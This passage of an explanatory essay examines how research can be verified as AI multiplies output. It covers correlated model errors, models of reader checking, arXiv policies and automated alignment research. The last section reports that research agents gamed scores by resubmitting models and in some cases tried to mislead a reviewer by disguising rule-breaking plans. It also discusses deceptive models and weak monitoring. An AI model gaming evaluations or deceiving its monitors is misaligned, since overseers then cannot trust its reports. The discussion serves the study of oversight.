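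The effect may be smaller in other settings. Huber and colleagues used a single paper in one field and chose two authors of extremely different standing. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and found that the prestige of an author's country or university made little difference (*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*). A famous person may matter more than a famous institution, or people may rate abstracts differently from full papers. Neither experiment involved AI, but a company's name probably matters too, as it apparently did when Bauerschmidt read OpenAI's manuscripts.

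### When many sources count as one

Machery's hiker asks a second stranger because two people who agree are less likely to be wrong than one. But if both learned the way from the same faulty map, the second answer gives the hiker no more reason to trust the first.

Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and each source is right 80% of the time. If one source answers yes, the odds that this is correct are 4 to 1. If five independent sources all answer yes, the odds are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If all five took their answer from the same AI model, the odds are still only 4 to 1.

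Answers from different AI models aren't fully independent, because developers train the models on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a collection of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

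Random choice is a low standard, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two strangers might also choose the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the pattern among accurate models, which would all give the same right answer and be marked wrong. The pattern still matters in practice because a researcher who wants a second opinion will naturally ask another of the best models.

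Kim, Garg and colleagues also studied what happens when one model marks the answers of others. Each marker overrated weaker models because it accepted any mistake it would have made itself. This inflation was often greatest for models from the same company as the marker. Markers also underrated better models, since they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

Sometimes nearly every model makes the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions that all 37 models in the study got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did.

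A majority vote doesn't remove these errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

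### Summaries of papers that share an error

A reader with no time to study the papers on a question might ask an AI system what most of them conclude. Even if the summary reports every paper accurately, without the overgeneralising that Peters and Chin-Yee found, the answer may still be wrong because many of the papers share an error. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, uses a model to work out when this happens and to predict which authors' papers busy readers will ignore, verify or trust.

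In Kuhle's model, a question has two possible answers and a large number of papers address it. Researchers write the careful papers independently, and each of these papers is correct with probability *q*, which is more than one half. A share *s* of the papers adopt the answer of one AI system, which is right with probability *p*. The summary reports the majority answer.

If the AI system is right, the majority is right too. If it is wrong, only careful papers can be correct, and they make up a share (1 − *s*)*q* of the total. The summary is then right only if

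(1 − *s*)*q* > 1/2, which means *s* < 1 − 1/(2*q*).

For *q* = 0.8, the limit is 37.5%. Suppose there are 1,000 papers and the AI system is wrong. If 300 papers copy its answer, 560 of the other 700 are correct. These outnumber the 440 wrong ones, so the summary is correct. If 400 papers copy it, only 480 are correct, and the summary is wrong.

The summary therefore gets worse suddenly at the limit. Below it, the summary is almost always right, because careful authors' independent mistakes don't add up to a majority, but above it the summary is right only when the AI system is. If *p* is 0.9, the error rate jumps from almost zero to one question in ten, and everyone who uses the summary makes the same mistakes.

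A small minority of authors could push a field past the limit if writing papers becomes easy while independent research takes as much work as before. Suppose one author in ten copies the AI system instead of doing independent research. If writing a paper takes as much work as the research behind a careful one, each copier produces twice as many papers as each careful author, and copiers' papers make up 18% of the total. If writing takes a ninth as much work as the research, each copier produces ten times as many, and their share rises to 53%.

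Kuhle then supposes that an AI system also reviews the papers and that the summary covers only those it accepts. The system accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer, but accepts one that disagrees only with probability *r*. The limit falls to 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*)). The table gives the limit for *q* = 0.8.

| Chance that a paper which disagrees passes review | Limit on the share of AI-written papers |
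|---|---|
| 100% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 28.6% |
| 50% | 16.7% |
| 25% | 0% |

Suppose again that the AI system is wrong, and that 200 of the 1,000 papers copy it. Of the 800 careful papers, 640 are correct and 160 are wrong. Without review, correct papers outnumber wrong ones by 640 to 360. If half of the papers that disagree with the AI system fail its review, only 320 correct papers remain against 360 wrong ones, and the summary repeats the AI system's mistake. If fewer than a quarter of the papers that disagree pass its review, the summary repeats the mistake even when nobody has used AI to write a paper.

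Kuhle's remedy is for the summary to draw on unreviewed preprints, which brings the limit back to 37.5%. But he notes that since October 2025, arXiv has accepted review articles and position papers in computer science only if they have passed peer review. A summary based on arXiv would therefore leave out any of these papers that reviewers had rejected.

The exact limits depend on strong assumptions. With only two possible answers, every careful author who makes a mistake supports the AI system's wrong answer. If these mistakes were spread over many answers and the summary reported the most common one, the limit for *q* = 0.8 would be about 44%. With two answers, the limit would double to 75% if papers written with AI adopted its answer only half the time and otherwise reached an independent one. On the other hand, careful authors often use the same data sets and methods, so their mistakes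 aren't fully independent, and most careful papers can be wrong even when AI plays no part.

The model also assumes that the summary gives every paper equal weight, whatever its evidence. In mathematics, one valid proof outweighs any number of papers claiming the opposite. In other fields, a summary could give less weight to AI-written papers. If they made up 60% of the total and each counted a quarter as much as a careful paper, their effective share would be 27%, below 37.5%. If they made up 90%, each would have to count less than a fifteenth as much to stay below that level. But authors don't always disclose their use of AI, so someone would first have to identify those papers.

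Mathematics, at least, seems well short of such shares. Epoch AI found that 6% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial contribution, and many of their authors presumably also did independent work. Kuhle's result is therefore more useful as a warning about fields that settle questions by combining many studies, such as medicine and psychology, than as a forecast for any one of them.

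### Instruments and software

People already trust many things they don't understand. Few patients or even doctors could explain in detail how an MRI scanner works, and scientists use statistical software without reading its code. If that is reasonable, it may seem unfair to expect more of an AI system.

As the objection says, users don't have to understand a source to trust it, but they usually have other grounds for trusting an instrument. Anyone can test a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water. If it is right at both points, it will probably be about right in between, because the liquid inside expands fairly steadily. It doesn't change when the manufacturer brings out a new version, and nobody has trained it to give readings that people find convincing. If it is wrong, other thermometers will give different readings.

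Trusting software without good grounds can do serious harm. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, in cases that relied on an accounting system called Horizon. Many of them had taken nothing. Faults in Horizon caused many of the shortfalls at hundreds of branches, though each may have looked like a separate theft.

Users have almost as good a reason to trust some AI systems as they have to trust a thermometer. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned its reputation in a contest whose organisers compared predictions with measured structures that the entrants had not seen. It gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, and biologists can test the prediction in a laboratory. They can reasonably trust it as they would an instrument, at least for proteins like those in the contest. An AI-written explanation of why a method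 failed is harder to trust in this way, because readers may have no measurement to compare it with and may find a wrong explanation as convincing as a right one.

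## Deciding which results to understand, check or trust

Readers who can't check every paper usually decide paper by paper which ones to check, largely by looking at who wrote them. In the paper where he studied summaries, Kuhle also models these decisions and predicts that making papers easier to write will lead readers to check a shrinking share of them.

### A rule for one reader

In the model, an author's reputation *ρ* is the chance that a result from that author is correct, and the reader knows it. She gains *V* from using a correct result and loses *D* from using a wrong one. She can also give up *c* to check a result and learn for certain whether it is correct.

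| Option | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Ignore the result | 0 |
| Trust it | *ρV* − (1 − *ρ*)*D* |
| Check it, and use it only if it is correct | *ρV* − *c* |

Checking is better than ignoring if *ρV* exceeds *c*, that is, if *ρ* is above *c*/*V*. It is better than trusting if the expected damage, (1 − *ρ*)*D*, exceeds *c*, that is, if *ρ* is below 1 − *c*/*D*. So the reader should ignore authors whose reputation is below *c*/*V*, trust those above 1 − *c*/*D*, and check the ones in between. For example, if *V* = 1, *D* = 2 and *c* = 0.2, she ignores authors below 0.2 and trusts those above 0.9.

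Readers have a fixed number of hours, so as the number of papers grows, checking one means giving up a more valuable use of that time. In his worked example, Kuhle sets *V* = 1 and *D* = 2 and spreads reputations evenly between 0 and 1. Authors gain 1 from each paper they write and another 1 if readers use it, so they write more as writing gets easier. The outcome depends only on readers' total hours multiplied by the effort of writing a paper and divided by the hours each check takes.

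When this ratio is 0.75, *c* is about 0.35 and readers check authors with reputations from 0.35 to 0.82. If writing takes a tenth of the effort and nothing else changes, *c* rises to 0.64 and readers check only those from 0.64 to 0.68. The table gives other results from Kuhle's equations.

| | Before | After writing becomes ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that readers ignore | 24% | 47% |
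| Papers that readers check | 52% | 6% |
| Papers that readers trust | 24% | 47% |
| Wrong results, as a share of those readers use | 4% | 15% |

Authors now write about nine times as many papers, but readers check the same number as before. Readers used to check papers by both a newcomer who is right 60% of the time and an established author who is right 75% of the time. Now they don't open the newcomer's papers, and they trust the established author's without checking. Kuhle points out that a journal could follow the same rule, rejecting unknown authors without review and accepting famous ones on their reputation.

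Readers use about 33 times as many wrong results as before and ignore about 33 times as many correct ones. Even after subtracting the damage from wrong results, they gain more than five times as much as before, because the authors they trust are usually right and there are many more papers to use. The model exaggerates this gain by assuming that using a paper takes no time, but it shows that a field can check a shrinking share of its research and still benefit from the growth in output.

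Kuhle also finds that the trend reverses only if the time needed for a check falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. Suppose again that writing takes a tenth of the effort. If checking becomes 2.5 times as fast, the largest speedup a better text could give the reader in the 50-hour example, the range is still only 0.59 to 0.70. If checking becomes ten times as fast, the range returns to 0.35 to 0.82. If it becomes twenty times as fast, readers have time to check everything. Proof checkers can achieve such a gain in mathematics, at least for results whose formal statements are easy to read. Doubling the number of qualified readers has the same effect as halving the time per check, but universities can't double that number quickly.

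### Why the stakes matter as well as the source

Whether a result deserves a check depends on the damage it could do if wrong, as well as on the source's reputation. Suppose a source is right 95% of the time, a correct result is worth 1 unit, and checking takes effort equivalent to 0.3 units. If a wrong result does 2 units of damage, trusting gives an expected gain of 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85, while checking gives 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65, so trusting is better. If a wrong result does 20 units of damage, checking still gives 0.65, but trusting gives 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05. Even ignoring the result would be better than trusting it, although it is probably correct. Checking becomes better than trusting when the possible damage exceeds 6 units.

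The damage from a wrong result grows as more people rely on it. If four projects use a result and each would lose 2 if it were wrong, the total damage is 8, which is enough to justify one shared check. Each project risks only 2, which is too little to justify doing the check alone, so each will trust the result. Someone has to organise or fund the check on behalf of all four.

Catalini and colleagues describe a similar failure across the whole economy. A company that uses AI output without verifying it keeps the gains while other people bear part of the harm, so the company verifies less than it should. They therefore want governments to treat the means of verification as a public good and to make companies liable for the harm they cause.

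They also explain why some checks cost much more than others. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage multiplied by the time an error takes to show up, divided by her experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. A more experienced expert can often see the problem sooner, but her time also costs more. If she has twice the experience of another expert and charges three times as much, her check costs 50% more.

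Catalini and colleagues consider a task safe to hand over to AI if AI does it more cheaply than a person and someone can afford to verify the outcome. They worry most about tasks that AI does cheaply but nobody can afford to verify, because companies will hand those over too. Much research falls into this group, including any analysis whose mistakes would appear only after years of further work.

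The two models differ on the value of unchecked work. Catalini and colleagues assume that it uses up resources and produces nothing useful, whereas in Kuhle's model, readers gain a great deal from sources that are usually right. Neither model has been tested against data on AI-written research. Which one fits better depends on how often the unchecked work is wrong and how much harm it does. Kuhle's assumption seems more realistic for a source with a long record on similar questions, while Catalini and colleagues' assumption fits better when a system produces results that look convincing but are often wrong.

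### Adding understanding to the model

Kuhle's reader gains the same amount from a correct result whether or not she knows why it holds, so the model has no place for understanding. A simple extension, which is not in his paper, adds it as a costlier option with its own benefit. Suppose that after checking a result and finding it correct, the reader can spend a further *k* to understand it, which brings her an extra benefit *U*. If she plans to do this, her expected gain is

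*ρ*(*V* + *U* − *k*) − *c*.

She should therefore go on to understand a correct result whenever *U* is greater than *k*. The author's reputation no longer matters, because she has already checked that the result is correct. The chance to understand a correct result also makes it worthwhile to check results from less reliable authors. If *V* = 1, *c* = 0.3, *U* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, the reputation at which checking becomes better than ignoring falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

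A quick check for correctness is valuable even to people who care only about understanding. Without one, a mathematician has to work through a result to find out whether it is correct, and the hours she spends on wrong ones are mostly lost. Suppose half of a source's results are wrong and each takes 50 hours to understand. She could spend up to 100 hours, on average, for every correct result she understands, though she would often find a mistake before the end. If a proof checker removed the wrong results first, she would spend 50 hours.

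*U* is large when people need to extend a result or base their goals on it, and close to zero when they only want to use it. It also includes benefits to others, since someone who understands a result can answer colleagues' questions about it. Readers who count only their own benefit will therefore understand too few results. Similarly, a project that counts only its own losses will check too few.

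### Looking quickly before checking carefully

The reader in Kuhle's model judges a paper only by its author, but a real reader can glance at the abstract before deciding what to do. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) models how much such a quick look can achieve. Readers or their software look briefly at *K* results and then check at most *B* of them carefully. A fraction *p* of the results are informative, meaning that a careful check would teach the reader something about the question she is studying. *J* measures, in bits, how much the quick look reveals about whether a result is informative. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

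You proves that the share of informative results among those the reader checks can't exceed

*p* + 0.59 × √(*JK*/*B*),

or 100% if the formula gives more than that. Without a quick look, the reader would choose at random and the share would be *p*. The other term is the most that looking first can add. Because of the square root, looking at four times as many results can at most double this extra amount.

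The formula gives only an upper limit. How close readers get to it depends on the kind of hints they get from the quick look. Suppose a field has 1,000 results, 50 of them informative, and its experts have time to check 20. If they choose at random, they will find one informative result on average. They could instead use one of two hypothetical screening programs.

The cautious program flags only 3 of the 50 informative results, and no others. It provides almost no information about the rest, so the experts check those 3 and choose the other 17 at random, which gives them 3.8 informative results on average. The generous program flags 60% of the informative results and 30% of the others, which makes a list of 30 informative results and 285 others. If the experts check 20 from this list, they find only 1.9 informative results on average. Both programs provide the same amount of information,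 about 0.013 bits per result, for which the formula allows up to 10.5 informative results among the 20 checked.

The difference becomes much greater with more results. With 10,000 results in the same proportions, the cautious program identifies 30 informative ones, so all 20 that the experts check are informative. The generous program's list gets longer but no better, so the experts still find only 1.9 informative results among the 20 they check. You reaches the same conclusion for scores that vary continuously. If the scores follow a bell curve, looking at more results helps very little, but it can help a lot if a few results deservedly get extremely high scores. You suggests testing this by doubling the number of results and seeing whether the best few candidates improve.

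An abundance of AI-written research therefore helps readers most in fields where they can occasionally tell beyond reasonable doubt that a result is excellent, as with a Lean proof of a famous conjecture. So many abstracts now promise a breakthrough that the promise no longer helps readers identify one.

Some of You's assumptions are hard to meet. The model treats results as independent and assumes that every check takes the same amount of time. It also leaves out authors who try to fool the screening, although You acknowledges that they could imitate the features a screening program looks for. Finally, it assumes that a first look at each result takes little expert time. In the earlier example, spending a quarter of an hour on each of 1,000 results took 250 of a field's 1,000 reading hours. With the cautious program, software takes the first look, and the experts keep those hours for careful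 checks.

### Five questions, and five results to try them on

These models suggest five questions to ask about a result before deciding how to treat it.

1. How much damage would it do if it were wrong, including to people other than the reader?
2. How much later work depends on it?
3. Is there a check that takes much less time than reading it?
4. Has anyone graded the source on similar questions?
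5. Will people need to extend the result or choose their aims by it?

The table applies them to five invented results that AI systems might produce.

| Result | Damage if wrong | Later work | Cheap check | Source graded | People extend it or choose by it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technical lemma with a Lean proof | Small at first | Possibly a lot | Yes | Not needed | Seldom | Check |
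| A predicted protein shape, used to pick an experiment | One wasted experiment | Little | No | Yes | No | Trust |
| A higher dose of a common drug | Deaths | Medical practice | No | No | Yes, when choosing treatments | Check with a trial |
| An argument that a line of research can't succeed | Years of lost work | A whole field | No | No | Yes | Understand |
| A small variation on a known theorem | None | None so far | Perhaps | No | No | Ignore |

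A proof checker can confirm the lemma's proof in minutes, so the source's track record hardly matters. Somebody still has to read the formal statement, which might take half an hour if it uses only standard definitions from a shared library. Nobody needs to understand the proof unless its method turns out to be useful elsewhere.

A biologist can trust a protein shape predicted by a program like AlphaFold because the program has a good record on similar proteins. She is also about to run an experiment that relies on the shape, so she will soon find out if it is wrong. If she planned to give patients a drug based on the same prediction, an error would do much more harm, and she would need to check the prediction first.

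An AI system's record on exam questions, however good, would not justify giving patients a higher dose of a drug without a trial. Trials are expensive, so most proposed doses won't get one, and doctors should then keep to the old dose. A doctor who uses the new dose after a successful trial needs to understand what the trial measured and in which patients, but not every step by which the drug works.

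The argument against a line of research resembles the paper that Nguyen rejected, which concluded from six failed signals that no signal could work. Researchers would abandon promising projects if they believed the argument, and no program can check whether its conclusion follows. At least one specialist has to work through all of it. The others can rely on her as long as they can question her about it, which takes each of them an hour instead of the fifty needed to work through it themselves.

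Mathematicians lose almost nothing by ignoring a variation on a known result, because they can look it up if they ever need it. Ignoring a result is the easiest decision to reverse, provided somebody stores it where others can find it.

A result that was reasonable to trust at first may need checking later. If a thousand papers come to rely on an unchecked calculation, the possible damage from an error is no longer small, and somebody should check it even if the source has a good record. People could use citation counts to decide when to check, for example by checking every result that more than ten others depend on.

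If understanding a result takes 50 hours, experts with 1,000 hours can understand 20 results and do nothing else. They could instead spend 600 hours understanding 12 results and 250 hours checking another 50, at five hours each. That leaves 150 hours to decide which results to understand, check or trust, which is nine minutes for each of 1,000 results. The field could then use 62 results with some confidence, but it would understand eight fewer. This is probably better for a medical field, but pure mathematicians who value results mainly for their ideas might reasonably prefer to understand 20.

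### Who sorts the results

Nine minutes is very little time to answer five questions about a technical paper, and if output grew tenfold, there would be less than one minute. An AI system could do the sorting, but people would then have to trust that system and any other system they used to check its decisions.

People can check the sorting without repeating it, so this regress is less harmful than it may appear. Suppose they spend 1,000 hours on the results, 100 hours checking how well the system sorts, and 10 hours checking that check. If each further level takes a tenth as long, the total never exceeds 1,112 hours, and in practice they would stop after two or three levels. This works only if a short check can reveal most of the errors at the level below, which is doubtful when the same AI model does both the sorting and the checking. A model that rates an unfamiliar idea as worthless when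 sorting will probably approve that rating when checking.

People can also choose which decisions to hand over to AI systems. A reader loses *V* (1 in the earlier example) if an AI system's error leads her to ignore a correct result, and *D* (2 or 20) if it leads her to trust a false one. So it is usually safer to let an AI system decide what to leave out than what people can use unchecked.

When AI discards a good result, nobody notices, because an unread result causes no visible problem. Readers do eventually discover some of the false results they trusted, when an experiment fails or a bridge cracks. To find out what they are missing, experts have to read a random sample of the discarded results. Suppose a system discards 900 results, 5% of which deserved attention. A random sample of 60 would include three of these on average, and would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.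 At half an hour per result, reading the sample would take 30 hours.

A random sample will also contain results that the sorting system rated as odd or unimportant. Some of these are worth reading, since new ideas need some attention before they can catch on, as Chu and Evans suggested. If every reader used the same system, a new idea that it rated poorly would have no other way to reach them. Different groups could avoid this by using different systems, or by setting aside a few hours for papers that someone finds interesting.

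People still have to decide what their field should care about, such as whether they would rather understand a beautiful theorem or check a useful one. They can decide this once and write it into the rules, instead of deciding again for every paper.

### Rules that institutions already use

Preprint servers have had to adopt rules quickly because they are the first to handle the growing number of papers. On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions had doubled in two years, and September's submissions alone generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

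The submission limit has made little visible difference so far. Contaldi reports that arXiv had received 31,672 papers by 23 October, 14% more than in the whole of October 2025. He had expected a modest effect, because most of the growth came from more people each writing one or two papers. Only 23.5% of September's mathematics papers had an author who appeared on three or more that month, so the limit could have affected at most that share. If all 13,536 people who wrote September's mathematics papers submitted two a month, mathematics alone would receive about 27,000, more than three times its September total.

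Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now lets its human moderators' time determine how much science enters the record. She argues that a researcher with AI tools can get from one question to the next in days, and that the work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Her objection is good if arXiv's purpose is to store research. The limit applies regardless of whether a paper is correct or useful, so it delays a productive author's third good paper as readily as a bad one. It also keeps out unrefereed papers that could correct an AI-written summary, and Kuhle considers such papers the main advantage of a preprint server. But moderators have to look at each submission, and arXiv can't add moderators at will. The limit is easier to defend as protection for moderators than for readers, who can ignore papers they don't want.

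Another arXiv rule screens new submitters by reputation. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. Previously, an email address from a reputable institution was enough. The change closely matches Kuhle's model, which predicts that newcomers will find it harder to get attention as the number of papers grows. The rule saves moderators time because the endorser vouches for the newcomer, but it disadvantages capable outsiders who know nobody in the field.

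arXiv also uses a cheap check. It suspends authors for a year if a paper contains clear proof that they didn't check what an AI system wrote. CERN Courier (2026) gives references to papers that don't exist as one example, and a leftover instruction from the AI to fill in the real numbers as another. 404 Media quotes the reasoning behind the rule, which is that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper". A moderator can confirm in a minute that a reference doesn't exist, and the discovery says a lot about how carefully the authors worked. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcome the ban but warn that it may be impossible to police at scale. It also catches only careless authors. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues would have passed if their references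 were real, although specialists rejected their conclusions.

Other rules screen papers by type or subject. The Decoder notes that arXiv may extend its peer-review requirement for computer science reviews and position papers to other fields if those fields get similar waves of AI-written submissions. Cohen (2026), the director of the social science preprint server SocArXiv, writes that the server turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, to relieve its moderators and give them time to write a policy. Banning a subject takes almost no time, but it excludes good papers along with bad ones.

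None of these rules is based on how much damage a result could do or how many people will rely on it. That is understandable, because a moderator can count an author's submissions far more easily than she can predict a paper's influence. Companies that release hundreds of results at once are better able to do some of the sorting. OpenAI did a little of this in October by publishing only the results it considered significant and supplying Lean proofs for some of them. A company could save readers more time by describing each result in a line or two that covers the claim, whether a program has checked it, who has read the formal statement and which earlier results it depends on.

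Registries of verified proofs already organise some of this information. The Archive of Formal Proofs, which began in 2004, collects proofs written for the proof checker Isabelle. Its editors review submissions but rely on Isabelle to confirm that each proof is correct. The maintainers keep older proofs working as Isabelle changes. The volunteers who run Mathlib demand more, and objected to Math Inc's sphere-packing code, for example.

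A registry that accepts any proof that passes a checker can grow as fast as AI systems write proofs, as long as someone reads the statements. Mathlib can grow only as fast as people review code, but mathematicians can learn from what it contains. If the two are kept separate but linked, a mathematician could use a lemma from the registry because its proof passed the checker, and if many people used that lemma, someone could rewrite it for Mathlib.

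## What the reading limit means for alignment research done by AI

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. AI companies want AI systems to do much of this research, so people will have to decide which of its results to understand, check or trust. They can tolerate fewer mistakes than mathematicians can, because a mistake could lead them to release a dangerous system.

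### Why alignment is a hard case

The systems doing the research are closely related to the ones people are worried about. Suppose a company asks a model to test whether its successor deceives users. If the model is deceptive, its report may be false. Even if the model is honest, it may overlook some kinds of deception, and people who read only its report won't notice them either.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that people could be badly misled even if the AI systems doing alignment research aren't scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals of their own. A company can't put a powerful new model somewhere it could do serious harm just to see what happens. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and someone has to judge how much these reveal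 about the new model. Bowkis and colleagues think people often get such judgements wrong without realising it.

Some alignment research is easier to judge. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it. For the first, people only have to check whether a number goes up, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. The second resembles ordinary science, where people argue about what an experiment means but can run another one to find out. The third is conceptual research, such as identifying how a future system might go wrong, where people can do little except think and argue. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating the first two kinds and much less so about the third, because people have a weak record of settling questions in fields like philosophy and futurism.

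People may also discover mistakes in alignment research too late. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and this mistake did little harm before later experiments and theories led physicists to abandon the idea. But if a company wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe, it may release the model before anyone discovers the error.

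### How much research AI systems already do

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, its estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic also reported running roughly 30,000 agents at once. These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to rate the work.

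OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI met this goal by its own metrics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

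How often researchers intervene is a rough sign of how closely they follow the work. If the rate falls, the agents may have improved, or the researchers may have stopped looking. OpenAI's figures can't show which happened, because an AI system decided which tasks had succeeded.

If 30,000 agents each write one 400-word page a day, they produce 12 million words daily. At Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute, reading one day's output once would take about 840 hours, or a full working day for 105 people. Those readers would have no time to check anything, and the agents would write another 12 million words the next day.

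A company could easily reduce this load, since many agents only write code or run experiments for other agents. If every hundred agents wrote one page between them, one person could read all 300 pages in a little over eight hours. But she would then depend on the agents to decide what to tell her. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledges a similar problem with the company's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him as saying that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

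Human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI systems can take over some of the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems tried to reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. However, reproducing a result does not show whether the experiment was a good one.

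### What people had to read in one experiment

The best evidence on how well AI systems can do alignment research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and following harmful instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small language model. The agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, read one another's results, and could use about half an hour of computing for each attempt.

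A separate program scored every trained model on three to five tests. It calculated how far the method had closed the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score on each test, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. With two tests, closing 40% of one gap and 10% of the other gives √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. A method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on a single test. The program also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

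The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. Their top-ranked methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. The methods chosen for closer study still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced almost all the faults in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to develop an idea of their own. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. At the rates Chen and colleagues give, running five agents for 48 hours costs up to $960, excluding training compute, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

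Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 5 points better than it really was. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and kept the model's other abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat.

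The agents tried 1,601 methods. Before each attempt, the agent had to write a short paper explaining the method, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the result. This prevented agents from inventing a justification afterwards and gave people something they could read. If each paper had 1,500 words, reading them all would take about 168 hours, and reading the ten winning ones about an hour. To accept that a method raised the scores, though, a person needs to know what the tests measure and how Chen and colleagues kept the agents from seeing the answers, but she can skip the other papers and most of the code.

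AI systems did much of the remaining reading. One monitor read each program for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared it with the paper. A third searched the agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer, for instance by disguising a plan that broke the rules. None of the cheating produced a winning method. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so the reviewer may have missed the same things as the researchers.

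Later in the project, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the agent brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the score covers only the ten faults. Someone still has to decide whether a model that does well on them is safe, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that their agents can make that decision.

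### Slowing down so that people can follow

One response is to develop AI more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that AI systems that help build their successors could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models. Researchers now have plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time for work including alignment, more testing and the study of what happens inside models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

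Amodei is mainly concerned with understanding AI systems rather than keeping up with research about them. He comes closer to an argument about reading time in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under one proposal, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him describing this as a speed limit "to make sure humans stay in the loop".

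Whether a delay helps readers depends on how much research the AI systems produce in the meantime. Suppose agents produce 100 important alignment results between one model and the next, and people have time to understand 20. If the company waits twice as long and the agents produce nothing more, people can understand 40. If the agents continue at the same rate, people can understand 40 out of 200, the same share as before.

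Amodei's waiting period exempts safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so agents could produce even more alignment research during it. OpenAI saw a similar shift in August, when it restricted work on its Astra model. In the training work OpenAI analysed, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased computing for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

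A delay would still help if people had a fixed list of questions to settle before each new model, such as whether the model can hide its intentions from a monitor. They could spend the extra weeks on those questions and ignore the rest of the research. More readers would also help. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and plans to move more than 100 others, about as many as the 105 readers in the earlier example.

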